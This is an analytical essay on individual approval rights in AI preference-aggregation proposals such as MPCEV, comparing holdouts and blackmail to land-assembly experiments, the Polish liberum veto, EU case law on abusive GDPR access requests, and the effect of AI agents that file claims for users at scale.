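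The rules changed as well as the number of sellers, so the two extra sellers may not explain all of the rise from 28% to 50%. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (2011) found that deals fail more often when the buyer must honour each contract whether or not he gets the rest of the land. Failure rates also varied widely in earlier experiments, from zero to 59.4% with an average of 9.8%, according to DeSantis and colleagues. Most of the experiments that Winn and McCarter reviewed gave sellers no way to earn money except by getting a high price, which probably encouraged them to hold out.

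A survey by the economist Javier Portillo, which Isaac and Kitchens (2022) summarize in *Experimental Law and Economics*, finds that holdouts occur in many experiments but that contingent contracts and competition between landowners reduce them. In Winn and McCarter's game, for instance, the share of sellers who refused profitable offers fell from 22.6% to 6.7% when the buyer could buy a less valuable plot elsewhere.

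Another way to encourage agreement is to reward people who say yes when too few others do. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post by one of the three researchers who ran the experiment, describes a game in which owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if the project fell through. By the second half of the sessions, total sales were 35% higher than without the bonus, and the project got the agreement it needed nearly twice as often.

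These experiments confirm that people refuse offers they would be better off accepting, but groups of two or four sellers are too small to test a theorem about large numbers. American oil fields provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Landowners above the same oil field generally do better to run it as a single unit. Lehrer and Neeman cite research showing that as late as 1975, more than a century after the first discovery of oil in the United States, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unified, despite general agreement that unification was efficient. This suggests that a large gain shared by everybody is not always enough to produce an agreement, though the case doesn't isolate private information as the cause.

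### An approval is not a plot of land

Neeman defines a property right as the right to exclude everyone else from using a scarce resource, and adds that owners can ordinarily sell it. Steve's approval right lets him exclude only wishes about him, so in principle he has less power to hold out than a landowner.

How much less depends on whether the AI can drop only the part about Steve from a wish about many people. If it can, the others lose little if he refuses, so they have no reason to pay him much for his approval. This resembles the case of the speaker whose hosts can turn people away at the door. If it can't, each person's refusal blocks the whole wish, and Mailath and Postlewaite's result becomes relevant. The same happens if Steve persuades a judge that the road itself concerns him.

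When a refusal does block something, an approval right may be harder to buy out than a plot of land. A developer can often build elsewhere, which keeps landowners' demands down, but only Dave can approve a wish to change Dave. In the factory example, each resident had to receive nearly as much as the largest loss anyone might have, which was 1. The cost of similar plots usually limits land values, but there is no market price for being a different sort of person. Dave can say that no sum would compensate him for losing his character, and his claim is hard to dismiss because other people may say the same sincerely.

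It is also unclear whether Dave should be able to sell his approval. Cederborg's rule depends only on whether he would approve of the AI's counting a preference, so it leaves open whether he may approve because he is paid. Letting him sell would permit some deals that benefit everyone, but it would also give other people a reason to threaten him. If he can't sell, he has less reason to hold out for money, though he could still refuse in order to influence the outcome, as Steve did to get the spare room.

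Finally, economists' measure of efficiency counts every gain, including gains from the malicious preferences that Chang would exclude. By this measure, a heretic who refuses to suffer for the fanatics' pleasure could be blocking an efficient outcome, but a supporter of approval rights will consider his refusal a success. The laboratory results and the theorem measure how often a veto blocks a worthwhile deal. For land or clean air, this is usually a fair measure of the harm. For preferences about people, it overstates the harm when some of the gains come from wishes that the right is meant to exclude.

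## Can the right be used for blackmail, or extorted from its holder?

The harm a refusal does depends on what the disappointed people wanted, and the right response to the refusal depends on the holder's reason for it. Suppose a new strain of flu reaches a village every winter, and an AI can make a vaccine only from the blood of one resident, Vera. Her neighbours want her to give a sample. Their wish is about her but isn't for her sake, so she may refuse to let the AI count it.

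### Three people who say no

Let c be how much worse off giving blood would leave Vera, after allowing for her own protection from the flu, and let t be the payment her neighbours offer. If c is negative, she would want to give blood even without payment.

| Vera is | Cost of giving blood | What she would do if she knew t was the last offer | Her answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere objector | c is greater than t | Refuse | No |
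| A holdout | c is between 0 and t | Take the money and give blood | No |
| A blackmailer | c is less than 0 | Give blood, however small t is | No |

No payment would be enough for a sincere objector whose faith forbids giving blood. A holdout wants a larger share of what the vaccine is worth to other people. If the talks fail, she is no worse off than if nobody had asked her. A blackmailer wants the vaccine too, so she would be worse off if the talks failed. She threatens to harm herself in order to harm her neighbours more. The difference between the two can be tiny. If Vera dreads the needle slightly more than the flu, she is holding out when she demands money. If she dreads it slightly less, the same demand is blackmail.

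The AI receives the same report from all three, and asking for reasons may not help, since anyone can claim to share the objector's faith. The neighbours could test the holder by offering nothing and waiting, because a blackmailer, unlike an objector, loses by waiting. But a blackmailer who knows about the test has a reason to wait as long as an objector would, and people fall ill in the meantime.

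In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg calls the fanatics' position "non strategic", which means they aren't bluffing the heretics. A blackmailer, by contrast, has to convince people that she will do something she doesn't want to do.

### When is a threat to refuse credible?

Suppose the vaccine is worth 2 to Vera, after subtracting the discomfort of the injection, and 10 in total to her neighbours. She says she will refuse it unless they pay her 6.

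| | Vera gives blood | Vera refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours pay 6 | Vera 8, neighbours 4 | Vera 6, neighbours −6 |
| The neighbours pay nothing | Vera 2, neighbours 10 | Vera 0, neighbours 0 |

Vera gains 2 by giving blood whether or not the neighbours pay. If they know this, they will pay nothing and she will give blood anyway.

Her threat works if she can commit herself to it. She could irrevocably instruct the AI to count the wish only if she has received 6. The neighbours would then have to choose between 4 and 0, so they would pay. They could also commit never to pay, which would leave Vera to choose between 2 and 0. Whoever commits first wins, but if both sides commit at the same time, nobody gets a vaccine.

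An approval right could let people make such commitments without giving anything up. Conditional approval lets Dave and Erin give up their habits together, but it also lets Vera make her demand binding. Dave's condition describes what he would do anyway, since he would rather keep cracking his knuckles if Erin keeps humming, while Vera's commits her to a refusal she would regret. The AI can't tell the two kinds of condition apart unless it knows what each person really wants.

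Vera can also build a reputation. Suppose she refuses one winter, and her neighbours then pay her 6 every winter afterwards. If she values each winter's payoff at a fraction d of the previous winter's, refusing once is worthwhile when

8d/(1 − d) > 2/(1 − d),

which means when d is more than a quarter. But her neighbours can build a reputation too. If going without the vaccine for one winter would end her demands for good, they gain by doing so whenever d is more than 0.4. Both sides therefore have a reason to look stubborn.

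A threat is most convincing when the default outcome hurts other people much more than it hurts the person making the threat. If Vera is young and healthy, she may lose only 0.1 by refusing, and her neighbours can't be sure that so small a loss will make her give in. If they think there is a 70% chance that she will refuse, they can expect only 3 on average if they pay nothing, so they do better to pay and keep 4. Vera can strengthen her position by stocking up on antiviral drugs. If she no longer needs the vaccine at all, the needle alone is reason enough to refuse, which makes her a holdout whose refusal is fully credible.

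Some decision rules reward stubbornness even when nobody makes a threat. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes an AI that rescales everyone's utility function to have the same variance and then maximizes the sum. In Cederborg's example, a man called Bob considers one option perfect and all the others equally worthless. If there are N options, his utilities have a standard deviation of about 1/√N on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling this to 1 stretches the gap between his favourite and everything else to about √N. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2. With 10^22 options, Bob would outweigh about 50 billion such people. Bob is sincere, but if the AI relied on what people said about their preferences, others could gain influence by claiming to have preferences like his.

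### One threat replaces another

MPCEV stops the fanatics from threatening to have other people hurt, but it lets everyone, including the fanatics, threaten to withhold approval. Under PCEV, the fanatics can threaten each heretic with a loss of up to pM, where p is the fanatics' share of the votes and M is the badness of the maximum punishment. Under MPCEV, a refusal makes each of the others worse off by at most the difference between what she would get if the AI counted the wish and what she would get if it didn't. This difference is very small for a wish about Dave's knuckles.

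The threat to refuse can be very large when many people need something that only one person can provide. Suppose the disease is a plague that will kill half of humanity, and everyone needs Vera's blood. If the good future is worth G to each person, her refusal leaves each of them worse off by G/2 on average. With one fanatic in a thousand, pM is larger than this only if the maximum punishment is more than 500 times as bad as the good future is good. Vera's threat could therefore be as large as that of a moderately cruel group of fanatics. But her refusal can't leave people worse off than the default outcome, while M has no such limit.

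A very capable AI could probably find another source for the vaccine, so Vera could only threaten to delay it. The neighbours could also say that they want a vaccine and don't care whose blood it comes from. If the AI goes by the content of preferences, this wish isn't about Vera, so she can't refuse it. That defeats her blackmail, but the AI might then take her blood without asking, just as it might knock down Steve's house to build a swimming pool. A separate rule against taking anyone's blood by force would protect her but, like any right strong enough to protect her body, would also let her bargain with it.

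She may also want something other than money. If Vera is a fanatic, she could demand that her neighbours approve of the AI counting her wish to see them punished. The new threat could then bring back the fanatics' original one.

### Extorting a yes

Powerful people can make such demands without having rare blood. Suppose Karl owns a factory and wants his workers to give up drink, which he considers sinful. He tells Lena that she will lose her job unless she lets the AI count his wish about her. If approving would make her worse off by 3 and losing the job would make her worse off by 5, she will approve, and an AI far more capable than Karl will then have a reason to keep her sober. Karl can make this demand only because MPCEV counts such wishes when the person they concern approves.

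Karl's threat must also be credible, since dismissing a good worker costs him money. But he has hundreds of workers, and dismissing one would frighten the rest. Lena has one employer and gains little from a reputation for defiance. Repeated dealings therefore favour the person who faces many weaker people.

MPCEV's wording may offer some protection, because the test is whether Lena *would* approve. If the AI considers her as she is, under Karl's threat, she would approve. If it considers her without the threat, she would not, and Karl gains nothing by threatening her. The AI could still let her accept genuine offers. An offer gives her a chance to be better off than if Karl had never spoken, while a threat makes her worse off unless she complies. Karl could blur this distinction by claiming that he was going to dismiss her anyway.

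If the AI relies on approvals that people actually give, it could keep them secret. Lena could then refuse and tell Karl that she had approved, much as a voter can after a secret ballot. Secrecy also makes approvals harder to sell, because the buyer can't check whether they were given. But if Lena is still drinking a month later, Karl can guess what she did. Secrecy works best when many other things affect the result, so it does little for the most personal matters, such as Dave's knuckle-cracking, where a lack of change shows everyone who refused.

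Revocable approvals would let Lena change her answer once she had found another job, so Karl would have to keep up his threat for as long as he wanted her to stay sober. But Vera could also approve, wait until the village depended on the vaccine, and then demand money not to withdraw her approval. Revocability also doesn't help people whom the AI has already changed. If Dave approves under pressure and the AI removes his liking for knuckle-cracking, he will no longer want to revoke his approval.

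A designer could also make the protection non-waivable, so that nobody can approve certain preferences about herself. Karl would then have no approval to extort. If the ban covered every preference, it would prevent Dave and Erin's bargain, and Steve could no longer welcome a rival's wish to beat him at chess. A ban on approving only hostile preferences would do much less harm, but somebody would have to decide which preferences are hostile. Karl would probably insist that he is concerned for his workers' health, and if the AI believed him, it would count his wish without asking the workers.

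People may also want to buy a refusal. A company that sells flu remedies could pay Vera to withhold her blood. When many people each hold a veto, this is much cheaper than buying consent, because the buyer needs only the cheapest refusal. Suppose each of n people would refuse for a price equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The lowest price is then 1/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.01 in a group of a hundred.

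### The liberum veto

Foreign governments bought refusals of this kind in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. The Commonwealth's nobles regarded one another as equals, so their deputies passed laws unanimously. Under the *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto", any deputy could object to a law. At first an objection stopped only that law, and the other deputies often persuaded or frightened the objector into backing down. From the mid-seventeenth century, an objection to one law also cancelled everything else the session had passed, because the deputies treated its laws as a single whole. In 1688 the Sejm broke up before it had elected a speaker.

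About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of these failures to the veto. The paralysis was worst under Augustus III (1734–1763). According to Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, only one Sejm during his reign, that of 1736, passed any laws.

Many of the men who broke up sessions of the Sejm had private reasons. Kazimierz Pac did so in 1702 after the king passed him over for an office at court. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, who had led the campaign for reform, broke up the Sejm because they feared it would annul a division of estates from which they had profited. They often gave other reasons in public. In 1746 the Sejm ended because deputies objected to debating by candlelight, but Perłakowski names a provincial governor, Antoni Potocki, as the driving force. Kosińska, in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie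 wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*, a history of how foreign powers used the veto, dismisses the objection to candles as a pretext.

Kosińska also describes how Russia bought refusals. In years when the Sejm met, Russia set aside about 20,000 roubles for bribes, along with furs, jewels and other presents. It kept a network of paid agents and sometimes hired deputies to break up the session. From 1720 Russia and Prussia signed a series of treaties to keep the Commonwealth weak and its constitution unchanged. A bribed deputy fits none of the three descriptions of Vera. He had no objection of his own and asked his fellow deputies for nothing, but refused because someone outside the parliament had paid him.

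Bribery did not always work. Russia spent heavily in 1718 but failed to break up the Sejm because the king and the nobles stood together, and Russia and Prussia failed again in 1724 and 1726. The Commonwealth might have lost its independence even without the veto, because Russia also had an army, which it used in 1733 to put its own candidate on the throne. *Incredible commitment* (2025) offers a further explanation, based on the family trees of senators. It proposes that a few powerful men gained so much influence that they no longer had much stake in the state's survival. Like Vera with her stock of antiviral drugs, they had less to fear from the default, so they couldn't credibly commit to political agreements, and the king was too weak to settle their disputes.

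In 1773 a deputy named Tadeusz Reytan tried and failed to stop the Sejm from approving the first partition of the country among its neighbours. Kosińska thinks this may have been the only time anyone used the veto as its defenders imagined, as one honest man's protest among people who were corrupt or afraid. Russia, which claimed to be the veto's protector, demanded that the Sejm ignore him and threatened to abolish the state if it didn't.

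Reformers had tried to end the veto before then. On 16 May 1764 Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, called for majority voting in a speech that Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, calls famous. The Czartoryskis' party restricted the veto that year, while one Russian envoy was ill and his replacement was inexperienced. Catherine II of Russia later had senators abducted and imposed a treaty that restored it. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto. The Sejm that adopted it met as a confederation, a form of assembly that decided by majority, so no single deputy could block it. Russian and Prussian troops occupied the country the following year, and by 1795 the state no longer existed.

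### A veto over laws and a veto over persecution

The liberum veto also has defenders. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* argues that its main effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country while other parts of Europe were fighting religious wars. Perłakowski also thinks historians have described the veto too negatively. In his view, the real danger was the practice of breaking up whole sessions, and the veto itself also expressed the nobles' right to speak freely.

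Li, Roland and Xie (2022), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, give a theoretical reason why an individual veto might keep the peace. In their model, a king and the other members of his council interact over many periods. In each period, any member may fight for the throne, and the winner may propose to persecute other members and seize their property. If the king can proceed despite one member's objection, and everyone cares enough about the future, all the members fight in every period, because staying out doesn't protect a member from persecution and winning gives her the chance to seize someone else's property. If each member can veto any persecution, the throne is no longer worth fighting for and nobody needs it for protection.

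Li and colleagues find that judges can take the place of the veto only if they have close enough ties to the potential victims and cannot later join the council. Otherwise the king can buy them off. In a later version, Li, Roland and Xie (2023) conclude that in a society with little cohesion, only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of such fights.

An approval right is more like this veto against persecution than like the liberum veto. A Polish deputy could block taxes, treaties and the size of the army, which concerned everyone, while Lena can block only wishes about herself. A hostile government could bribe whichever deputy was cheapest, but anyone who wants to stop the AI from changing Lena would have to pay Lena herself. This advantage disappears if the right covers every decision that affects her, or if a wish about a thousand people needs approval from all of them.

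The holder of a right also has more to bargain with when a single refusal cancels more things. A deputy who disliked one tax could destroy a whole session's work, and other people would pay a great deal to prevent or cause that. Vera can bargain over a vaccine if the AI drops only the wish she refuses, but she could also bargain over the roads and the school if it adopted the village's wishes as a single package.

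## How have courts dealt with strategic use of rights over personal data?

People in the European Union have individual rights over the data that organisations keep about them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the first step in using these rights is a subject access request, in which a person asks an organisation for the data it holds about her, as Peter Nowak did. The organisation has a month to respond and normally can't charge. If it breaks the rules and this harms her, she can claim compensation. Because a request costs her almost nothing, courts have had to decide what to do when somebody makes one with an ulterior motive.

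These rights only partly resemble an approval right. Giving Nowak a copy of his exam script doesn't deprive anyone else of a road or a spare room. An organisation can also protect itself from a strategic request by answering it properly, whereas Ann and Bo lose their road if the AI accepts Steve's refusal. The official purpose of the right of access is to let people find out what happens to their data and check that it is lawful, so a judge can ask whether a request serves that purpose. Dave, by contrast, needs no purpose beyond wanting to stay as he is. Preferences are also much easier to misreport because they are in people's heads, while an organisation's records exist whatever anyone says about them. The right to have data erased is closer to an approval right, but the main court cases on abuse are about access.

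### The optician's newsletter

In March 2023 a man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in the German town of Arnsberg, by entering his details on the company's website and agreeing to their use. Thirteen days later he sent the company a subject access request. The company refused and asked him to drop the matter. He persisted and claimed 1,000 euros in compensation, so Brillen Rottler asked the local court to declare that it owed him nothing. He counterclaimed for at least 1,000 euros for the harm he said the refusal had caused.

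The company relied on press reports, blog posts and lawyers' newsletters, which said that he routinely subscribed to companies' newsletters, asked for his data and then demanded compensation. He replied that his request was legitimate. If the company was right, he had no interest in the data and hoped the company would refuse his request or make a mistake.

The Arnsberg court asked the CJEU for guidance, which came on 19 March 2026 in the CJEU's *Rechtssache C-526/24* (2026). The GDPR allows an organisation to charge a fee or refuse when requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and gives repetition as an example. This man had sent Brillen Rottler only one request. The judges held that even a first request can be excessive, since the word can refer to the nature of a request as well as to the number. They also relied on a general principle that nobody may invoke EU law for fraudulent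 or abusive ends. To establish abuse, an organisation must show two things:

1. *Objective circumstances.* The person has met the formal conditions for using the right, but the request does not serve the right's purpose.
2. *Abusive intent.* The person wants to gain an advantage from the rules by artificially creating the conditions for it.

The organisation bears the burden of proof, and the judges set a high standard because refusing a request is an exception to a general duty to help people use their rights. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union rules that a first data* stresses that the organisation must prove abusive intent "unequivocally". A court should consider whether the person had to provide the data, why he provided it, how soon afterwards he made the request and how he behaved. Public reports of similar claims may count against him, but only if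 other evidence supports them.

The judgment also allows a person to claim compensation for a wrongful refusal even if nobody has misused her data, and the harm need not reach any minimum level. But she must show that she suffered actual harm, not just that the organisation broke a rule. She gets nothing if her own free decision was the determining cause of that harm, so someone who hands over data in order to create a claim can't get compensation from the company for losing control over them.

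The first safeguard takes away the right in a particular case, which requires proof of intent to abuse it. The second leaves the right in place but removes the profit. It also requires a court to judge why the person handed over the data, but if the court gets this wrong, an honest person loses only the compensation and can still see her data.

### Eight pieces of evidence

On 1 July 2026 the Arnsberg court applied the test and ruled for the company. Lawyers writing on Mondaq list eight indicators that the court relied on. An honest person might have done most of the things on that list, and a more careful abuser could have avoided them.

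| What the court noted | A possible innocent explanation | How an abuser could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| He gave his full name, though the newsletter needed only an email address | Many people fill in every box | Leave the name out |
| The newsletter advertised discounts at branches in western Germany, and the online shop did not deliver to Austria | He said that he regularly stayed in Düsseldorf | Choose a shop that delivers to Austria |
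| He made the request soon after subscribing | He had second thoughts | Wait a few months |
| He faxed the request on a full letterhead, which disclosed more data | It was his usual stationery | Send a short email |
| He did not complain to the data protection authority | The law lets people go straight to court | Complain to the authority first |
| He stayed away from the hearing, although the court had ordered him to attend | He was ill | Attend |
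| Public reports described similar claims | He had met many organisations that broke the law | Have no earlier claims |
| He called himself careful with his data but kept subscribing to newsletters | People are inconsistent | Don't claim to be careful |

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) finds the decision convincing overall but questions some of the evidence. The GDPR lets people choose between complaining to an authority and going to court, so a person who goes to court is using the law as intended. The court also assumed there were many unreported cases, which is hard to check.

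The court was right not to rely on any single sign. Suppose that one request in a hundred is abusive, and that each of three signs appears in 90% of abusive requests and 10% of honest ones. Each sign then multiplies the odds of abuse by nine. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the probability of abuse is about 8% after one sign, 45% after two, and 88% after three.

This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but some of the court's signs probably aren't. The full name on the form and the letterhead on the fax may both come from a habit of writing formally. If so, they are little more than one piece of evidence, and a court that counts them as two will be too confident. The public reports are probably the strongest evidence, since few honest people repeatedly sign up for newsletters and demand compensation each time, but the reports exist only because he had done this before.

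### Seventy-seven complaints

The CJEU had recognised a year earlier, in case C-416/23, that a pattern can also have an innocent cause. In February 2020 a man, F R, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that a company had not answered his access request within a month. The authority refused to deal with the complaint because he had sent it 77 similar ones in about 20 months, each against a different organisation, and had also telephoned regularly.

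In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (9 January 2025), the CJEU held that the number of complaints a person files cannot by itself show abuse. If 77 organisations ignore her requests, she has 77 valid reasons to complain. A fixed limit would therefore give the least protection to the people whose rights organisations violate most often. The data protection authority must show that she had an aim other than protecting her rights, such as paralysing its work. A large number of complaints can help show this if, for example, she has no connection with many of the organisations and the content of her complaints also suggests that she wants to flood the authority.

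The authority could not rely on its workload either. The judges said that heavy users may take up far more of an authority's time than other people, but that EU states must give authorities enough resources to handle every complaint. Once an authority has proved abuse, it may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act, whichever is proportionate. The fee cannot serve as a general deterrent, because complaints remain free unless the authority has shown abuse. The judges left the Austrian courts to decide whether F R had acted abusively. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered excessive complaints in six cases, which Schönherr's *Austria* (2025) discusses.

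The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also considered whether an authority could dismiss a complaint as an abuse of rights. Its binding decision, published on 14 July 2026, concerned a dispute between the Flemish broadcaster VRT and noyb, a privacy organisation that brings complaints. According to Mondaq, the board linked the question to the provision on excessive complaints that the CJEU had interpreted in F R's case. It also relied on the general principle against abuse and cited the Brillen Rottler judgment several times. Complaints to authorities and requests to companies are therefore coming under much the same test.

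### Whose behaviour is the problem?

Companies and data-rights advocates see different problems. The law firm Freshfields says people have increasingly "weaponized" the right of access to provoke mistakes and extract compensation. heise online's *GDPR*, a news report on the Brillen Rottler judgment, refers to "data protection trolls" who have made a business of doing so. For a small company, paying a doubtful claim may be cheaper than fighting it in court.

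noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) puts the blame elsewhere. It says that the Austrian authority had arbitrarily limited people to two complaints a month, even if organisations violated their rights almost every day. It also accuses authorities across the EU of inactivity. On this view, a person with 77 complaints may simply be someone who insists on an answer. The CJEU partly agreed, observing that complaints help authorities to discover violations. A complaint may therefore be strategic, in the sense that someone brings it to change how companies behave, and still serve the purpose of the law.

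Companies welcomed the Brillen Rottler judgment, but lawyers who advise them doubt that it will help much in ordinary cases (Mondaq, *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler*). A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a request costs 200 euros to answer and a wrongful refusal would cost 1,000 euros in compensation. Even ignoring legal fees, the company should refuse only if it is more than 80% sure that a court will agree. Answering is usually cheapest, and it also defeats the abuser's plan because it leaves no violation to claim for.

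Employment disputes show another limit. A dismissed employee may request her data partly to look for evidence and partly to press her employer to settle. She handed over the data years ago because the job required it, so most of the facts that counted against the newsletter subscriber are absent. HSF Kramer, another law firm, expects the ruling to change little in such disputes. The employee may also want to know what the records contain. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), describes abuse as a request made for the "sole purpose" of claiming compensation, so a request with mixed motives probably doesn't qualify.

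In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant in part to make abusive requests easier to refuse. According to *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026), a post on a consumer law blog, the draft states that people should use the right of access only to protect their data. Its example of misuse is someone who tries to provoke a refusal to demand compensation. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) adds the example of an employee who makes a request to push up a severance payment. The employee resembles Vera demanding money for her blood, because the employer is paying her to drop the request.

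The organisation would still bear the burden of proof, but the standard would be lower. As McCann FitzGerald's *Blocking Bad-Faith DSARs* explains, an organisation would need only "reasonable grounds" for believing that a request is excessive. Suppose that two signs counted as reasonable grounds in the example with three signs. A request with two signs would have a 45% probability of being abusive, so most of the people refused on those grounds would be honest.

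The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the proposal in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler* reports that they wanted to keep the full burden of proof on organisations and to require abusive intent. The proposal was still a draft when the CJEU ruled the following month. The judgment lets organisations refuse abusive requests under existing law, which weakens the case for a lower standard.

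### Could the same test protect an approval right?

Suppose a judge applied this test to the spare room that Steve and Bo both want. She would presume that Steve has an honest reason for refusing to let Cy's preference count, and Bo would have to prove otherwise. Bo might show that Steve had always welcomed Cy's opinions about him until one of those opinions could keep him from getting the room. If Steve also minded Cy's interference a little, his motives would be mixed and the judge would probably uphold his refusal.

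The rule about numbers also applies here. Everybody wants Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, so he may have to refuse thousands of wishes, while a neighbour whom nobody wants to change refuses none. If the AI counted refusals, Dave would look like the worst abuser, when he refuses so often because so many people have nosy preferences about him. Rationing refusals is risky for the same reason, even if software could produce millions of them.

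The limit on damages could discourage people from creating a problem in order to sell the solution. Suppose Erin has never hummed, but starts when Dave moves in and then asks for money to stop. A judge could let her hum and still deny her the payment, because she created the nuisance to profit from it. The judge would still have to find out when and why Erin began to hum, but that is easier to investigate than how much she enjoys it.

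The test is much weaker against an abuser who is patient or has never done it before. If Vera has never sold her approval before and says that her faith forbids her to give blood, there may be no emails, dates or earlier claims to contradict her. Punishing provable patterns still makes it harder to turn the right into a business, because someone who must wait for months, choose plausible targets and attend hearings can't make as many claims. But limiting the number of claims doesn't protect a vaccine that a single refusal can block.

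Mistakes would also do more harm. If a court wrongly lets an optician keep a man's newsletter records from him, a higher court can later order the company to hand them over. But if a judge wrongly overrides Dave's refusal, the AI may change him so that he no longer wants to appeal. A judge would therefore need even stronger proof of abuse than the CJEU requires, and more disguised holdouts and blackmailers would succeed.

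## What changes when AI agents exercise personal rights for millions of people?

The man who demanded compensation from the optician had to find a suitable newsletter, write a legal request and fight a lawsuit under his own name. Few people would go to that much trouble for 1,000 euros, and the same reluctance would limit strategic use of an approval right. Steve would have to notice that the AI might build a road, work out an argument that it concerns him, and then face Ann and Bo in the street. An AI agent, a program that acts for its user with some autonomy, can do nearly all of this for him.

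### What an agent removes

Scholars of public administration divide the burden of dealing with officials into learning the rules, complying with them, and enduring the stress and indignity. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each of these burdens with tasks AI agents can do, such as explaining a regulation, filling in a form, or repeatedly calling about a rejected application.

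Most obviously, agents make filing cheaper, so people will file claims that weren't worth the effort before. A person expects to gain from filing a claim when pV > c, where p is the probability that it succeeds, V is what success would be worth to her and c is the cost of filing. Suppose Steve would pay £200 to be rid of the road and has one chance in ten of getting a scope claim accepted. The claim is worth £20 to him, so he won't spend an evening on it if he values the evening at £60. If an agent can file it for 20 pence, he will file it, and he would do so even if his chance of success were only slightly better than one in a thousand. Somebody still has to read the claim, but if that takes £30 of an official's time, Steve has no reason to take it into account because he doesn't pay for it.

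An agent can also find claims that Steve would have missed. He may hear of five local decisions a year, while software can check every local decision for some effect on him. Even a small saving of effort can lead people to make more requests. Schmitz and colleagues cite research finding that an app for requesting city services in Boston increased reports by 33%.

Agents also make it easier to learn which claims succeed. If one wording of a scope claim works 10% of the time and another 12%, it takes about 4,000 trials of each to tell them apart reliably. No individual could make that many claims, but a company whose agent serves a million people could compare their results within days. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to give every user the negotiating power of someone who makes such deals all the time (*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic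 Research). This would weaken the European courts' test for abuse. The strongest evidence against the newsletter subscriber was his history of similar claims, and an agent's users could have no such history because each could make a first and only claim with the skill of somebody who has made thousands.

Finally, agents can act together, which sometimes helps the weaker side. Karl can pressure his workers one at a time to let the AI count his wish that they stay sober. If a single agent represents all of them, it can refuse for everyone at once, and he can't dismiss his whole workforce. But acting together also lets people with weak claims put pressure on someone who has done little wrong.

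### Six thousand couriers

Before AI agents were available, American lawyers learned how much pressure coordinated claims can put on companies. Many companies require customers and workers to settle disputes individually through private arbitration and forbid them to sue as a group. Most claims are too small to be worth a lawyer's time, so the companies expected few claims and often agreed to pay most of the arbitration fees.

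In 2019 about 6,000 couriers for the delivery company DoorDash filed individual arbitration claims through one law firm. DoorDash owed a filing fee of $1,900 for each of them, nearly $12 million in all, before any arbitrator had considered a claim. It refused to pay, and in *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020) a federal judge in California ordered it to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of the couriers, as its contract required. Amazon later faced about 75,000 arbitration demands over recordings made by its Echo speakers, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue.

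The fees gave a courier with a weak claim almost as much leverage as one with a strong claim. A claim with a one-in-ten chance of winning $500 is worth $50, but DoorDash saves money by settling it for anything under $1,950. The companies had written these clauses themselves, and many of the claims may have been sound, but the pressure to settle came mainly from the cost of processing the claims. The law firm also had to recruit thousands of couriers and collect their details, which a company whose agent already acts for a million people would not need to do.

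### The evidence so far

Most of the available evidence concerns chatbots that write letters. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for AI-caused surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain a public service. They looked for cases among 2,288 services in 12 countries and kept only those where officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI, which left 84 cases in 11 countries. In 87% of these, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

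The researchers found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. Their cases therefore mainly show what happens when filing becomes easy, and provide little evidence about agents that find claims, learn from the results or coordinate. The study also doesn't prove that AI caused the surges, some of which began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It may have missed less obvious cases too, because AI use is easy to recognise in a rambling legal letter but not in a short form that an agent has filled in.

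Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, are one of the more serious examples. Some of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances of winning. That fits the inequality above, since people will file more claims when c falls even if p stays the same.

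More claims do not necessarily mean more abuse. The leader of Newport City Council in Wales told a committee that AI-assisted complaints had risen by 90% among those the council considered valid and by 77% among the rest (Thomas, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). These percentages come without totals and depend on the council's ability to recognise AI-written text, but they suggest that AI helps people with valid complaints at least as much as people with invalid ones.

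### AI-written access requests

On 11 November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence*, which requires organisations to treat access requests that people write with AI like any others. A request is valid if the person is clearly asking for her own data, even if it cites foreign laws or court cases that don't exist. The ICO acknowledges that such requests are often long, repetitive and confusing, but says that AI also gives people the confidence to ask.

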